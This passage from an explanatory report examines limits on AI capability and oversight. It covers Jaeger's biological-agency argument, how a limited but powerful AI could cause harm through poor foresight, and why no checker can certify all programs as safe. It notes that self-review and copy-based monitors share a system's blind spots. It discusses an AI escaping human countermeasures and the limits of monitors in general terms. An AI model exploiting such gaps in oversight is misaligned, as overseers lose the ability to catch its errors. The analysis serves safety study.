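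All these numbers are far below Lloyd's limits on what matter can compute, but they don't measure ability. For the pinball, a ten-million-fold improvement in precision added only ten bounces. On some tasks, 10^23 times as much computing might also bring only a modest gain, while on others a much smaller increase might be enough to surpass everyone. Forethought also sets aside human obstacles such as regulation, and says that progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits. The estimate does show that no known law of physics stops machines near their present level.

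### The argument that AI lacks a living body

A different argument concerns artificial agents alone. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that a system has to be organised like a living thing to be a real agent. He means more by a body than this report does. Here, a computer program is embodied when it runs, because it occupies a machine that has a location and uses energy.

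Jaeger's first point is that organisms make themselves. A cell's enzymes help produce its other parts, which keep the enzymes working. Biologists call this autopoiesis, and Jaeger thinks it gives every organism a goal of its own, to stay alive. A program's goals, by contrast, come from the people who wrote or trained it. His second point is that computers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, the genes help build the machinery that reads them, so the two can't be separated. His third point is that organisms live in a "large world", where problems are vague and information is scarce or misleading, while an algorithm has only its data and instructions. He concludes that no purely algorithmic system will have general intelligence, and predicts that if anyone creates such intelligence artificially, it will come from a biological laboratory.

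Andrea Roli, Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that an algorithm can't discover new uses for things in the open-ended way that organisms do. A screwdriver, for example, can also open a tin of paint or hold a door shut, and no list of its uses could be complete.

The lack of a complete list of an object's uses limits people as well as machines. Nobody knows every use of a screwdriver, and a system that learns can suggest one that its programmers never wrote down. Jaeger could answer that the system only recombines what was in its data. That might be true, but someone would still have to show which useful tasks this makes impossible.

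Jaeger's argument about goals shows at most that a program isn't an agent in his biological sense. KataGo beats human players at Go even though it didn't choose to play. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outperform people on particular tasks. His definition of general intelligence includes setting one's own goals, so a machine that did every human job better than people, but only when told to, would not qualify. That definition doesn't, however, limit how much effect such a machine could have.

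He also claims that a simulation of a living thing lacks some of the original's properties, and offers mathematical arguments that any such simulation must be incomplete. Even if those arguments are right, an incomplete imitation, such as an aeroplane's imitation of a bird, can be good enough for most purposes, or better than the original.

The theorems in the earlier sections don't support Jaeger's conclusion. Breuer's and Wolpert's proofs apply equally to a mouse, a person and a data centre, so they give no reason to think artificial agents will remain less capable than living ones.

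### Limited agents can still do harm

An agent can be dangerous without knowing everything. The smallpox virus has no knowledge, yet it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The danger from an agent with goals depends on whether it can do enough in its situation to achieve them despite the people trying to stop it. Those people are also finite, and are limited by the same chaos and missing information.

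Ignorance can cause harm. In 1935 people released cane toads in Australia to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread across much of the country and poisoned native animals that ate them. The people who released the toads were able to change a continent without being able to foresee the effects. An AI system with great power and ordinary foresight could make larger mistakes of the same kind, even if it had no hostile aim.

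The limits make some fears less reasonable, such as the plan that begins with a tone of voice, or an AI that can foresee every countermeasure. They also leave room to resist an AI, as the exploitable Go programs show. But the adversary that beat KataGo could practise against a fixed copy for as many games as it needed. Someone facing an unfamiliar AI system might have only one attempt and might not know its weaknesses.

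### Why no agent can fully check itself

Any agent that uses its own judgement to check that judgement may miss a fault, because the fault may also affect the check. In the same way, a wooden ruler that has shrunk still measures exactly 30 centimetres by its own markings. This limit applies to a person who wonders whether he is biased and to an AI system that reviews its own reasoning.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent set of axioms can't prove its own consistency if it is rich enough for arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. A stronger set may prove that the first is consistent, but then the same question arises about the stronger set.

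No program can correctly classify all others as safe or unsafe. Suppose a checker could do this by reading their code. Someone could then write a program that obtains its own code, runs the checker on it, and does something harmful if the answer is "safe" and nothing if the answer is "unsafe". The checker would be wrong either way. This program works like the counterpredictive device, except that it acts against a verdict instead of a prediction.

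Engineers can still certify many particular programs. A checker may answer "don't know" when it can't decide, and engineers can restrict themselves to programs simple enough to check. For example, they can test a noughts and crosses program on all 5,478 positions. Large neural networks are much harder to certify, because nobody can list all the situations they might encounter, or always say precisely what "safe" means in each. A proof about the code would also depend on the computer working as designed.

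People face similar limits on knowing themselves. They can't read their own neurons, and someone determined to do the opposite of whatever he expects can't know his choice in advance. Wolpert's Theorem 1 rules out at most a person and an AI system each reliably inferring the other's conclusions, so it doesn't show that people can't oversee AI systems or that AI systems can't predict people.

A separate checker also has gaps, but they may be in different places from those of the system it checks, so it can catch some errors that the system misses. If the checker is a copy of the system, it will probably miss the same errors.
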